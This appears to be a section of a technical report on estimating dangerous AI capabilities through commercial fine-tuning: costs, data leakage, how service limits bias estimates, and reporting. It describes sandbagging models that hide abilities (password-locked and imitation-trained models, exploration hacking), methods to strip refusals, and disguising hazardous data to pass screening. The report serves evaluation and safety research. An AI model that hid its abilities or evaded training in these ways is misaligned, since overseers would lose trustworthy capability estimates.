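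If the model's success rate started at zero, an evaluator can learn almost nothing about its ability from the training curve. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could recover hidden abilities only if the model's first attempts were good enough, so a model that hides an ability completely would produce the same flat line as one that lacks it. The curve also doesn't show what somebody with the weights could achieve by training on demonstrations first. The evaluator should report the starting success rate and the number of successful attempts during training alongside the curve, so that readers can see whether the model ever had a success to learn from.

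## Paying for the work and protecting the data

Evaluators pay for each job they repeat to check a flat reward curve and for each extra setting in a supervised sweep. They pay for the training, the tokens the model reads and writes during the test, and sometimes for hosting the trained model. They also have to give their test material to the company whose model they are testing.

### What the services charge

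The GPT-4.1 prices below come from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, as of 21 November 2026. The o4-mini prices come from the July version, before OpenAI retired that model. Input and output are the tokens the fine-tuned model reads and writes. The list doesn't give a unit for token prices, but OpenAI normally charges per million tokens.

| Model | Training | Input | Output | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
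| GPT-4.1 | $25 per million tokens | $3 | $12 | November 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $5 per million tokens | $0.80 | $3.20 | November 2026 |
| o4-mini | $100 per hour | $4 | $16 | July 2026 |
| o4-mini, if the customer shared data | $100 per hour | $2 | $8 | July 2026 |

Using a fine-tuned model costs more than using the original. PE Collective's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026), a third-party guide, lists half-price rates for work that can wait up to 24 hours. Doubling those rates gives a price of $2 for input and $8 for output for the ordinary GPT-4.1. The fine-tuned version costs 50% more than that. By the same method, a fine-tuned o4-mini cost about 3.6 times as much as the original.

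OpenAI lists no hosting fee for fine-tuned models, but Microsoft charges by the hour for each one a customer has deployed, even if nobody uses it. Truong-Jones (2025), in *Hosting Costs?*, reported paying $1.70 an hour for a fine-tuned GPT-4o and asked how to pause the charge while the model was idle. At that rate, 12 models left running for a week would cost about $3,400.

Evaluators can avoid most of this cost by using a cheaper option for testing. Microsoft offers 24 hours of free hosting per deployment for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and lets customers test several models at once (Microsoft, 2025). A day should be enough if the evaluator has the test ready before deploying the model. Microsoft also sells reserved capacity by the hour, but an evaluator who works in bursts has little use for it.

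The budgets below use OpenAI's prices, which new customers can no longer get. Someone starting on Google Cloud can redo the calculations with Google's prices.

### Twelve supervised runs

The provider charges for the number of tokens in the training file multiplied by the number of epochs, according to Microsoft's *Understand ongoing non-infrastructure costs of AI agents*. If the 300 hacking tasks average 2,000 tokens each, the file holds 600,000 tokens, and a run of eight epochs uses 4.8 million. Rounded up to 5 million tokens per run, a sweep of 12 runs uses 60 million. Training costs $1,500 on GPT-4.1, at $25 per million tokens, or $300 on GPT-4.1 mini.

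The evaluator then has to test all 12 models. Suppose each model attempts 60 held-back tasks once. In a short test, it reads 2,000 tokens and writes 2,000 per task. In a long test, it takes 50 steps per task, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, 300 of them written by the model. Because the model rereads the whole transcript at every step, one attempt uses about 1.3 million input tokens. Providers charge less for cached text, meaning text that the model has recently read.

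| Item | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 60 million tokens | $1,500 | $300 |
| Short test, 720 answers | $22 | $6 |
| Long test, 720 attempts, no caching | $2,900 | $770 |
| Long test, 720 attempts, full caching | $900 | $240 |

Testing can thus cost more than training when the tasks are long. OpenAI also lists input and output for fine-tuned models at half the usual rate, apparently for the delayed service. That option suits the short test, but in the long test each command depends on the result of the previous one, so with a wait of up to 24 hours per step, a single attempt could take weeks.

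Most evaluators can afford to run a supervised sweep, but expert-written data can cost much more. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes an hour to write each of the 300 solutions, the training file costs $30,000, or 20 times as much as training GPT-4.1 on it. A student who already has data could run a smaller sweep on 240 tasks for about $220. That would cover three runs of two epochs, then one of four and one of eight, using 8.6 million tokens in total.

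### One reinforcement job

OpenAI charged for reinforcement fine-tuning by the hour. According to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, customers paid for time spent generating answers, grading them, updating the weights, and running any validation tests. They didn't pay for time spent checking or preparing the data, waiting in a queue, downloading the weights, or running the safety check on the finished model. In the guide's example, a job took six hours from start to finish and the customer paid for four.

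OpenAI published the log of a 20-step job in which the tenth step took 731.5 seconds. If every step took that long, the job ran for 4.1 billable hours.

| Phase | Seconds per step | Cost over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | 227 | $126 |
| Updating the weights | 402 | $224 |
| Testing on held-back tasks | 102 | $56 |
| Whole step | 732 | $406 |

A model-based grader costs extra because the customer also pays for its tokens. In the logged job, the grader would have read about 2.5 million tokens and written 1.4 million over 20 steps. At GPT-4.1's ordinary prices, that comes to about $17.

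Hourly billing makes the tasks evaluators care about expensive. OpenAI warns that difficult problems take longer because the model reasons more, and that grading with a reasoning model may take ten times as long as with another model. Live tools would add more time. Suppose each attempt makes 50 tool calls of 30 seconds each. Even if all the attempts run at the same time, the waiting adds 25 minutes to every step, or more than eight hours to the job. At $100 an hour, the waiting would cost over $800, twice the cost of the whole logged job.

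Reliable validation also adds to the cost. The logged job used only about 20 held-back answers per test, which is too few to detect a modest gain. Using 200 could raise the cost of validation from $56 to as much as $565 if the time grew in proportion. The evaluator could reduce this by testing every fifth step.

OpenAI did not charge customers for work lost through its errors, but it did charge for training completed before they paused or cancelled a job. It is unclear whether OpenAI refunded customers whose finished models failed the safety check. An evaluator training a model to stop refusing would have needed to ask, since they might have paid $400 for a model they couldn't use.

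Microsoft still offers reinforcement training to existing customers. It pauses a job when training and grading reach $5,000, which protects a small group from an accidental bill, but the customer can resume the job with no further limit. Microsoft also introduced a cheaper form of o4-mini training in April 2026. The announcement gives a price per token, but Microsoft's cost guide describes reinforcement training as charged by time, so an evaluator should check which applies before setting a budget.

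### How a small budget lowers the best score

An evaluator who can afford fewer runs tries fewer settings, and the best model they find is likely to be worse. How much worse depends on how much the settings affect the score. Suppose different settings produce models whose true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. The table shows how far above 50% the chosen model's true score would be on average.

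| Runs | Training cost on GPT-4.1 | Gain with a perfect test | Gain with a 60-task test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | $375 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 6 | $750 | 6.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 12 | $1,500 | 8.1 points | 5.0 points |

The last column is lower because a 60-task test has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the evaluator sometimes picks a model that scored well by chance. With that test, cutting the sweep from 12 runs to three saves $1,125 and lowers the expected true score by about 2.4 points. If the settings mattered twice as much, the expected true score would drop by between six and seven points.

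The same calculation suggests that an evaluator with a small budget would find a slightly better model with six runs and a 240-task test than with 12 runs and a 60-task test, at a little over half the cost if the answers are short. This only helps an evaluator who has that many spare tasks. One who doesn't can use earlier results to choose settings, which should work better than the random choice assumed in the table.

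Microsoft advises customers to begin with 10 to 100 examples and change one setting at a time, which saves money and makes it easier to see what each setting does. With three learning rates and three numbers of epochs, changing one setting at a time takes five runs, while trying every combination takes nine. But a high learning rate may work well only with few epochs, and changing one setting at a time can miss that combination.

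Worry about cost can also end a run too soon, because customers may not know how much they have spent. In *Fine Tuning Azure AI Foundry Practical Lessons* (2025), a personal blog post, a successful run on 10,000 examples cost about 100 Australian dollars, but the billing figures arrived 24 to 48 hours late. Evaluators should calculate the cost before they start, because if they stop early and find no improvement, the result reflects their budget as much as the model's capabilities.

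### What the developer learns about the test

Anyone who tests a closed model has to send the provider the questions, and fine-tuning also gives the provider the answers. A supervised training file contains the expert solutions, and a reinforcement job includes the reference answers or the code that checks for them. OpenAI automatically saved the prompts, the model's answers and the grades from each validation test during a reinforcement job on its own platform.

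If those tasks end up in the training data of a later model, the test no longer measures ability reliably. Suppose the next model can solve 40% of hacking tasks of this kind, but has seen 100 of the 300 tasks with their solutions and gets 90% of those right. Its overall score is 57%, so an evaluator who doesn't know about the leak would overestimate its ability by 17 points. Most limits of commercial fine-tuning make an estimate too low, but this one makes later estimates too high.

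The evaluator can check for a leak by withholding some tasks from the training uploads. A much higher score on the uploaded tasks than on the withheld ones would suggest a leak, provided the two sets were equally difficult. This check becomes less reliable over time, because the provider receives the withheld questions as soon as the evaluator tests a model on them.

Knowing the subject of a test can also change what a developer does, even when it acts in good faith. A company that sees a file of attacks on industrial controllers might reasonably train its next model to refuse such requests. The score would fall even though the model's ability hadn't changed, and someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals. A less scrupulous company could train the model to do badly on that one test.

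Evaluators can keep reference solutions on their own systems by running the grader there. Microsoft offers this option in preview and recommends it for scoring that needs access to the correct answers. The provider still sees the prompts and any correct answers the model produces. Supervised training has no equivalent option, because the training data must include the answers.

### The discount for sharing data

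When OpenAI launched reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, it offered a 50% discount to customers who gave up confidentiality by sharing their data sets with the company. Sharma wrote in *Fine-tuning updates* that the shared data could "help improve future OpenAI models". In July 2026 the discount halved the price of using the fine-tuned model but left training at $100 an hour. Customers had to agree to share their data before creating a fine-tuning job, and could check the job's record to see whether OpenAI had marked it as shared.

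Sharing data in return for the discount is a bad deal for an evaluator, though some businesses may find it a good one because a better future model could also help them. On 60 of the long attempts described above, the discount would save about $160 without caching, while tasks worth $30,000 could help train the next model that the evaluator wants to test. Evaluators should also check that nobody else in their organisation has switched on data sharing for the account.

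### Where the data goes and how long it stays

Eligible OpenAI customers can have their data stored and processed in the United States or Europe, according to *API*, an OpenAI index of help pages. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing with models released since 5 March 2026, so the surcharge doesn't apply to GPT-4.1.

Microsoft doesn't guarantee that data stays in one region when customers use its low-cost testing tier or Global Training, which costs less than standard training. In 2025, it told customers who needed that guarantee to use standard training in one of three regions, two in the United States and one in Sweden. A British institute that had to keep its material in the United Kingdom could not have used any of them.

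The data's location doesn't determine who can read it or how long the provider keeps it. Before uploading anything sensitive, evaluators need written answers to both questions, with separate answers for the training file, the fine-tuned model and the logs. They should also ask whether staff or contractors can read flagged files, because an automatic check will probably flag a file of hacking tasks.

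An agreement that the provider will retain nothing may not cover fine-tuning. A provider can discard a prompt immediately after answering it, but it has to store a training file at least until training ends, and the fine-tuned model for as long as the customer wants to use it. The model also contains part of the training data. In the FineTuneBench study, OpenAI's models could reproduce nearly all the news facts they were trained on, so an evaluator who deletes the file but keeps the model leaves much of the file's content on the provider's servers.

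Providers have good reasons to keep records. If a customer uses a fine-tuned model to commit a crime, the training file may show whether they intended to. Logs help staff investigate failed jobs and disputed bills. Keeping a file also saves the customer time, because once OpenAI has screened it, the customer can reuse it without another delay.

Evaluators also need to keep their own records instead of relying on the provider. OpenAI stored the answers and grades from reinforcement fine-tuning jobs in a product that it scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026. An evaluator who hadn't exported the results by then may have lost the evidence behind a published score.

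### Material that has to stay on the evaluator's systems

Some test material can't go to a commercial provider under any ordinary terms. A government institute may hold classified examples that it can't legally put on an outside company's servers. A biology group may have received laboratory details on condition that it didn't share them. Choosing a European data centre solves neither problem, because both restrictions concern who receives the material.

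*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) treats remote testing as a security risk to both the evaluator and the developer. It recommends combining confidentiality agreements with technical protections such as secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a computer that protect the data inside them. Self-serve customers can rarely negotiate such arrangements. If they use public examples instead of sensitive ones, they should record what they left out.

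An evaluator with permission to hold hazardous material doesn't automatically have permission to train a model on it. The provider's usage policies apply even if its automatic screening accepts the file, and an evaluator who breaks them could lose their account mid-study. The evaluator should check them for restrictions on hazardous research and on publishing results. They should also check for a ban on building competing models if they plan to train an open model on the fine-tuned model's answers so that others can repeat the work.

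A general statement in favour of safety research gives an evaluator little protection against any of these clauses. The evaluator should ask for a written exception that names the account, the type of data and fine-tuning, since permission to send hazardous prompts may not cover training. They should ask early, because an answer may take weeks.

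## How far the limits lower the estimate, and how to measure it

Each limit on a commercial fine-tuning service removes some way of training the model, which can make a capability estimate too low. The shortfall may range from nothing to most of the score, depending on the task and on what the estimate is for.

### The best score can only be equal or lower

The case for expecting an underestimate has two premises:

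1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can do every kind of training that the service offers, and other kinds as well.
2. The best result from a limited set of options can't beat the best result from a larger set that includes them all.

It follows that the best score anyone can reach through the service is no higher than the best score from unrestricted fine-tuning. Prompting fits into the same ordering, because a customer can always choose not to train. If P is the best score from prompting, R the best score through the restricted service and F the best score with free training, then

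P ≤ R ≤ F

F is not necessarily much higher than R, and the two are equal whenever the best method is available commercially. Since R is at least P, the restrictions can lower the estimate by at most F − P, the full gain from unrestricted training over prompting. Researchers can estimate this maximum on open models.

The elicitation gap also includes the evaluator's own shortfall, because few evaluators find the best method the service allows. If the model they end up with has a true score of s, the gap is

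F − s = (F − R) + (R − s)

Suppose F is 65%, R is 55% and s is 50%. The service accounts for 10 points of the 15-point gap between F and s, and the evaluator's limited search accounts for the other five. Spending more on the same service can recover only those five.

The first premise is slightly idealised. A provider may have better training code than an outsider could write, so someone with the weights might do worse than a paying customer. F is the best score anyone could reach, and a given thief may score well below it.

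### How an estimate can still come out too high

The ordering applies to true best scores, but evaluators see noisy scores from the models they happened to train. Suppose R is 45% and F is 50%, and two teams test their best models on 60 tasks each. If the errors are independent, the restricted model will appear better about 29% of the time. With 600 tasks each, that falls to about 4%.

Noise causes a larger error when an evaluator reports the score used to pick the best run, instead of that run's score on a separate final test. If 12 models all have a true score of 50%, the highest of their scores on a 60-task test will average about 60%. That 10-point error could easily be larger than the effect of a restricted service.

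With a small search budget, an evaluator who has the weights can also get a worse result than one who uses the fine-tuning service, because they have many more settings to get wrong. After only three runs, their best result may be no better than the provider's defaults would have given.

Fine-tuning can also make a model better at the test, beyond restoring the ability it was hiding. The sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues included a model called Oak, which hid its ability only on a set of hacking puzzles. Oak scored 13 percentage points higher when the researchers gave it its password. Training it on one correct demonstration raised its score by 36 points, so about 23 of those points came from something other than removing the password lock. The demonstration probably improved how Oak approached the puzzles. The researchers also kept whichever version scored highest on the test, which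 adds some luck to the score.

In a more obvious case from the same study, most of the models won nearly every game of tic-tac-toe after training on one winning game. Their opponent always played the same way, so they only had to repeat the moves from that game.

It is hard to tell from scores alone whether training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can give identical scores before training, and that more data can raise the score in both cases. The paper proposes measuring how much predictive information the model absorbed from the training data. In principle, a large improvement from very little new information would suggest that the ability was already there.

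### The same score can suit one threat and not another

Before judging whether a service was good enough, an evaluator has to decide which threat the score is meant to describe.

| Threat | What can raise performance | A restricted estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse through the ordinary interface | Prompts, tools and repeated attempts | Usually accurate, or too high if training taught new skills |
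| Misuse by fine-tuning customers | The same service | Usually accurate |
| Stolen weights | Any training the thief can afford | Probably too low |
| Later training by the developer | All the developer's data, methods and computing | Probably too low |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model stops holding back after release | Too low unless the provider accepted examples close to the dangerous task |

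Someone who can only send prompts gains nothing from the training methods that the evaluator lacked, but they can still do much better than a simple test suggests. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied five ways to improve a hacking agent built on an open model with 32 billion weights. An attacker can make repeated attempts, allow more steps per attempt, rewrite the prompt after each failure, redesign the agent's workflow, or train the model on its own successful attempts. With eight hours on a single high-end AI chip, an attacker could raise the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, which would take a score of 50% to above 70%.

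Only the last of the five methods changes the weights, so a closed interface prevents little of this. An evaluator who skips the other four can't blame a low score on the fine-tuning service. But the 40% figure comes from 36 puzzles written for a high-school competition. Repeated attempts also help less against real systems, which may lock an account after a few failed logins.

A criminal who buys fine-tuning faces the same screening and has the same settings as the evaluator. The criminal may get somewhat further by disguising hazardous examples to pass the screening, which an evaluator can't do without breaking the usage policies. Evaluators who give an estimate for this threat should report how hard they tried to get their data accepted.

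A thief with the weights faces none of these obstacles, and training keeps getting cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite a method that combines LoRA adapters with lower-precision numbers to cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15. An estimate of what a thief could do with stolen weights in 2026 may therefore be too low by 2028. The developer can repeat the test as methods improve and withdraw the model if necessary, but this would not remove copies that had already been stolen.

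The developer's own later training is a separate problem. The developer may start its next version from the same model and add months of training on far more data than an evaluator could write. A test with 300 examples provides little evidence about that version's capabilities.

### What free training has added in practice

The most thorough public attempt to measure the effect of unrestricted training comes from OpenAI, a developer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before the company released its weights. They simulated a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar computing budget and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

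The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. On debugging laboratory protocols, the trained version remained below the experts, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that skill.

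Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser, so screening would have greatly lowered an outside evaluator's estimate there. But some of the gain might have been available without training, because when other developers' models refused the same questions, the team got around this with prompts.

The results for hacking were very different. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, with access to a command line and a browser. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the measurement uncertainty. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team also tried supervised training and two ways of choosing the best of several attempts at each step or task, but none added more than four percentage points.

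The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on that kind of work. F − P was small on these tasks, so using a commercial service could have lowered an evaluator's estimate by only a few points.

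OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Wallace and colleagues also say their estimate may be too low because their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were simple, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The result is also more than a year old, and unrestricted training may add more to a stronger model.

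Results from other open models support the distinction between refusal and knowledge. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models of one billion to 405 billion weights. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest.

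Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how dangerous a model is by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance rate. A model that is 85% accurate and complies with 5% of requests scores 0.04, while at 95% compliance it would score 0.81. The multiplication is crude, because a model may know less about the questions it used to refuse than about the harmless questions in the test. But it shows how an evaluator who can't remove refusals could miss most of a model's risk even without underestimating its knowledge.

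The study also measured one advantage of holding the weights. Removing refusals by supervised fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Editing the weights directly to suppress refusals caused almost no loss. A paying customer can't edit the weights, so even if the provider accepted their data, they might end up with a worse model than a thief would. The test used only 100 questions, and an AI model judged the quality of the answers.

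### What blocked examples can cost

Taylor and colleagues came close to testing data screening directly, because they trained the same models on examples from the tested task and on examples from other tasks. The results depended on how widely a model was sandbagging.

A model called Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task. Training it on one science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, so an evaluator with only harmless data would have recovered some of its hidden hacking ability. Oak underperformed only on the hacking puzzles. Training it on a general reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by seven points but did not raise its hacking score. One hacking demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by 36 points, and an evaluator would have missed that whole gain if a screen had blocked hacking examples.

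The team trying to identify the sandbagging models wrongly classified Oak as honest because they never trained it on the hacking puzzles. They ran out of time to set up training on tasks that use tools, so they trained Oak on reasoning and coding examples instead, and its hacking score didn't improve. An outside evaluator could make the same mistake if a provider rejected their hacking data.

The choice of training method can matter as much as the data. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid successful strategies. The models' scores stayed low throughout reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, but supervised training quickly recovered the hidden ability. An evaluator who can use only reinforcement fine-tuning, as with GPT-5 on Microsoft's service, could miss that kind of sandbagging completely.

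### Carrying a gain over from an older model

When an evaluator can fine-tune only an older model, they can use its improvement to guess how much the newer one would gain. Suppose the older model rises from 30% to 45% with fine-tuning, and the newer one scores 40% when prompted. There are at least three reasonable ways to carry the gain over:

- Adding the same 15 points gives 40 + 15 = 55%.
- Fine-tuning raised the older model's odds of success from 30:70 to 45:55, a factor of 1.91. The newer model's odds of 40:60 become 1.27 to 1, or 56%.
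- Fine-tuning removed 15 of the older model's 70 points of error, or 21%. Removing the same share of the newer model's 60 points of error gives 53%.

If the evaluator treats 50% as a danger threshold, all three estimates cross it, but the prompted score of 40% doesn't. The choice of method makes little difference here because the two models start from similar scores. It matters more when the newer model is much stronger.

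| Newer model's prompted score | Add points | Multiply odds | Remove share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 32% | 37% |
| 40% | 55% | 56% | 53% |
| 80% | 95% | 88% | 84% |
| 90% | 105% (impossible) | 94% | 92% |

There is no rule for choosing the right method. An evaluator who can train several models could test the methods by using each to predict the largest model's gain from the smaller models' results, then checking which prediction was closest. Google's four trainable Gemini models would allow a rough test of this kind.

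The methods all assume that the newer model responds to training as the older one did, so their agreement doesn't make the forecast reliable. At least two-thirds of the 15-point gain has to carry over for the newer model to reach the 50% threshold. If only half does, it reaches 47.5%.

The gain could easily be smaller on the newer model. If most of it came from teaching the older model to use tools, a newer model that already uses them well has little left to learn, as was true of gpt-oss on the hacking puzzles. If it came from removing refusals, the evaluator should count refusals in both models. For example, if 10 points of the older model's 15-point gain came from tasks it had previously refused, and the newer model refuses none of the tasks, it would be better to carry over five points than 15. Model size may matter too, since FineTuneBench found that GPT-4o learned less from the same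 commercial training than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

The gain could also be larger than predicted, because a newer model may refuse more than the older one, or may sandbag when the older one didn't. Training an older model that doesn't sandbag wouldn't reveal sandbagging in the newer one.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If each of the three scores comes from 60 tasks and the errors are independent, the 55% forecast has a standard error of about 11 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 34% to 76%. With 600 tasks per score, the range is still about 48% to 62%. Neither range accounts for doubts about the transfer. An evaluator can use the forecast as a reason to seek access to the newer model, but should never report it as that model's score.

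### Training the same model twice

The direct way to measure how far a service's restrictions lower the capability estimate is to train one copy of an open model under those restrictions and another without them, then compare the results. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Researchers have tested individual restrictions, for example by comparing adapters with full training, but separate results don't show the restrictions' combined effect.

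A useful experiment would compare at least four versions of the same model:

| Version | Training examples | Settings | Live tools in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | None | None | No |
| Restricted | Only those a screen would probably accept | Those a commercial service offers | No |
| Restricted, all data | All | Those a commercial service offers | No |
| Free | All | Any | Yes |

Suppose the four versions score 40%, 46%, 52% and 55%. The limited settings and missing tools then lower the score by three points, from 55% to 52%, and screening lowers it by another six, to 46%. Without the third version, the experiment would show only the total drop of nine points.

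Every trained version should get the same budget for computing and staff time, or the comparison will measure differences in spending instead of the effect of the restrictions. The researchers should repeat the comparison with a larger budget, since unrestricted training may need more runs before it outperforms the provider's default settings. Using a model with a known hidden ability, such as a password-locked one, would also show whether even unrestricted training recovers the model's full performance.

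Researchers would have to guess what the providers' screens reject, so they should run the restricted version with different amounts of hazardous data removed to see how the loss changes as the screen becomes stricter. The comparison also needs a large test. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference near 50% at the 5% significance level, each version needs about 1,570 independent answers. A ten-point difference needs about 390. Giving every version the same tasks should reduce these numbers.

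In a simpler version of the experiment, a researcher could train a Llama model on Amazon Bedrock, a commercial service, with its normal checks and settings, then download the same model and train it elsewhere without those restrictions. The researcher wouldn't have to guess how a commercial service works, though Amazon's checks may differ from OpenAI's or Google's.

For the unrestricted version, researchers without their own hardware could use Tinker, a hosted training service from Thinking Machines. As of May 2026, it supported open models from one billion to more than a trillion weights. Customers write the loss function and training loop and run them on their own computer, while the company operates the hardware that holds the model. This would let researchers build live tools into the training. They could also imitate a restricted service on the same system, so that differences in training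 code wouldn't affect the result.

Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, so researchers can't use it to measure what training all the weights would add. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives Tinker's default rank as 32 and recommends higher ranks for large supervised data sets, so customers can evidently choose the adapter's size. To train all the weights, researchers could run the Safety Gap Toolkit on their own hardware. On one machine with eight high-end chips, it can handle models with up to about 300 billion weights.

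Even a careful experiment would measure the loss for only one open model on one set of tasks. Applying the result to GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 would require assuming that it carries over from one model to another, as would applying a gain measured on an older model. But if several open models lost two points from the restrictions, and others never lost more than five, an evaluator could much better estimate how wrong a commercial result might be.

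### When a test can put an upper limit on risk

Decision-makers often want to know the most a model could do. Redwood Research distinguishes two problems that testers have to solve to find out. People may improve the model, and the model may perform better in use than it did in the test.

To estimate an upper limit on what attackers could achieve, testers stand in for them and try at least as hard. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The comparison depends on skill, labour and equipment. An evaluator using a commercial fine-tuning service can match a criminal customer of the same service. However skilled, the evaluator can't use that service to match a thief who has the weights, because the thief can use methods the service doesn't allow.

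Testers can train a sandbagging model not to underperform, to limit what it might do later. Redwood's argument for this approach depends on three conditions, and a commercial service can prevent each from being met.

| Condition | How a service can break it |
|---|---|
| If the model would underperform on the test, it also does so on the training tasks | Screening removes the tasks on which it is most likely to hold back |
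| The training penalises underperformance | Demonstrations are worse than the model's own best work, or the grader can't recognise a better answer |
| The training removes the behaviour it penalises | The learning rate is too low, the job is too short, or the model never produces a success to reinforce |

Unrestricted training doesn't guarantee these conditions either. Redwood describes ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. A model might hold back only on collusion (secret cooperation with other AI systems). If that task falls in the test half, the model is never trained on the task where it holds back. Evaluators with few tasks should therefore identify the ones on which a model would have most reason to hold back, and put some in each half.

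A model may also recognise its own writing. It could imitate demonstrations perfectly during training, then underperform when it notices that it is producing the text itself. Redwood suggests mixing human passages into model-written answers at irregular points, so the model can't tell whose words come next. A commercial customer could do this, because the method changes only the training file.

Evaluators could instead argue that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging. Redwood lists three kinds of evidence: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as models usually do. An evaluator can collect all of this with prompts alone, which would make fine-tuning less important.

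That argument has become harder to make. Redwood thought models at the time could barely reason about sandbagging. In 2026, Jang and colleagues found that leading models could reason explicitly about holding back during training when they had enough information about it. Taylor and colleagues' Cedar model had learned to imitate a weaker model, and neither its answers nor its pattern of scores looked suspicious to the testers. Its developers had trained it to do this, so it doesn't show that ordinary models do the same. But normal-looking scores are now weak evidence that a model is performing at its full ability.

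The conditions don't have to hold perfectly if the score is far enough below the danger threshold. An evaluator who measures a score of 15% against a threshold of 50% can tolerate a much larger elicitation gap than one who measures 45%.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge the likely error only if the evaluator describes how they obtained the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that without this information, a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about "a testing configuration". It cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation method affected the results far more than changing the model version.

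A report on a commercially fine-tuned model should include:

- The threat that the score is meant to describe.
- The exact base model, the service, and the dates of the training and of the terms that applied.
- The prompted and fine-tuned scores on the same tasks, with the number of tasks, the number of attempts, the uncertainty, and the number of refusals.
- How many examples the evaluator prepared, how many the provider rejected, and what the evaluator deleted or replaced. This should include material they withheld for security reasons.
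- Every setting tried, every failed run, how the evaluator chose the best one, and whether they used the final test to choose it.
- Evidence that the training changed the model, such as its score on the training questions.
- For reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader, the starting success rate, and the number of successes during training.
- The money and staff time spent.
- Which methods the evaluator couldn't use, and whether each was likely to make the score too low or too high.

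Forecasts carried over from another model belong in a separate table, with the method of calculation and the assumptions behind it.

An evaluator can report the most important facts in a few sentences, so that readers know not to quote the score as the model's limit. Here is an invented example: "Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 completed 45% of 240 hacking tasks (95% range 39% to 51%), up from 30% with prompting alone. OpenAI rejected our first training file, so we removed 120 of its 300 examples, including every complete attack. We trained six versions and could not use live tools. The score probably underestimates what someone who has stolen the weights could achieve with the model."

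Evaluators should leave some details out of the public version. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and didn't release the dangerous models, to avoid helping attackers. An evaluator can publish the number and type of rejected examples without the examples themselves, and give the full record to the developer or a government institute permitted to hold it.

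## Getting access outside the commercial service

An evaluator who needs more than a commercial service offers has to ask the developer for it. They could ask for a version of the model that doesn't refuse, an exemption from screening, an interface built for research, permission to work in the developer's offices, or to have the developer's staff do the fine-tuning. These requests differ in how much lost performance they could recover and in how much the evaluator would rely on the company whose model is being tested.

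| Request | What it restores | What it leaves unsolved | What the evaluator depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Answers that the public model refuses to give | Anything that needs training | The developer having removed refusals thoroughly and changed little else |
| Exemption from screening | Hazardous training examples | Older models, few settings | Permission that the developer can withdraw |
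| Research interface | Choice of method and settings | Any model the developer leaves out | The developer's choice of who gets in |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | The newest models and the best training methods | The evaluator's own search for something better | The developer trying hard |
| Work on the premises | Potentially everything | Whatever the agreement excludes | The developer's approval of staff, scope and publication |

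### A model that doesn't refuse

Some evaluators already get a helpful-only model. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided both the final version and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw chain of thought. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of its earlier o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

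When ARC tested GPT-4, it had neither the final version of the model nor the ability to fine-tune it. METR now gets the final version, but the list of what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't include fine-tuning.

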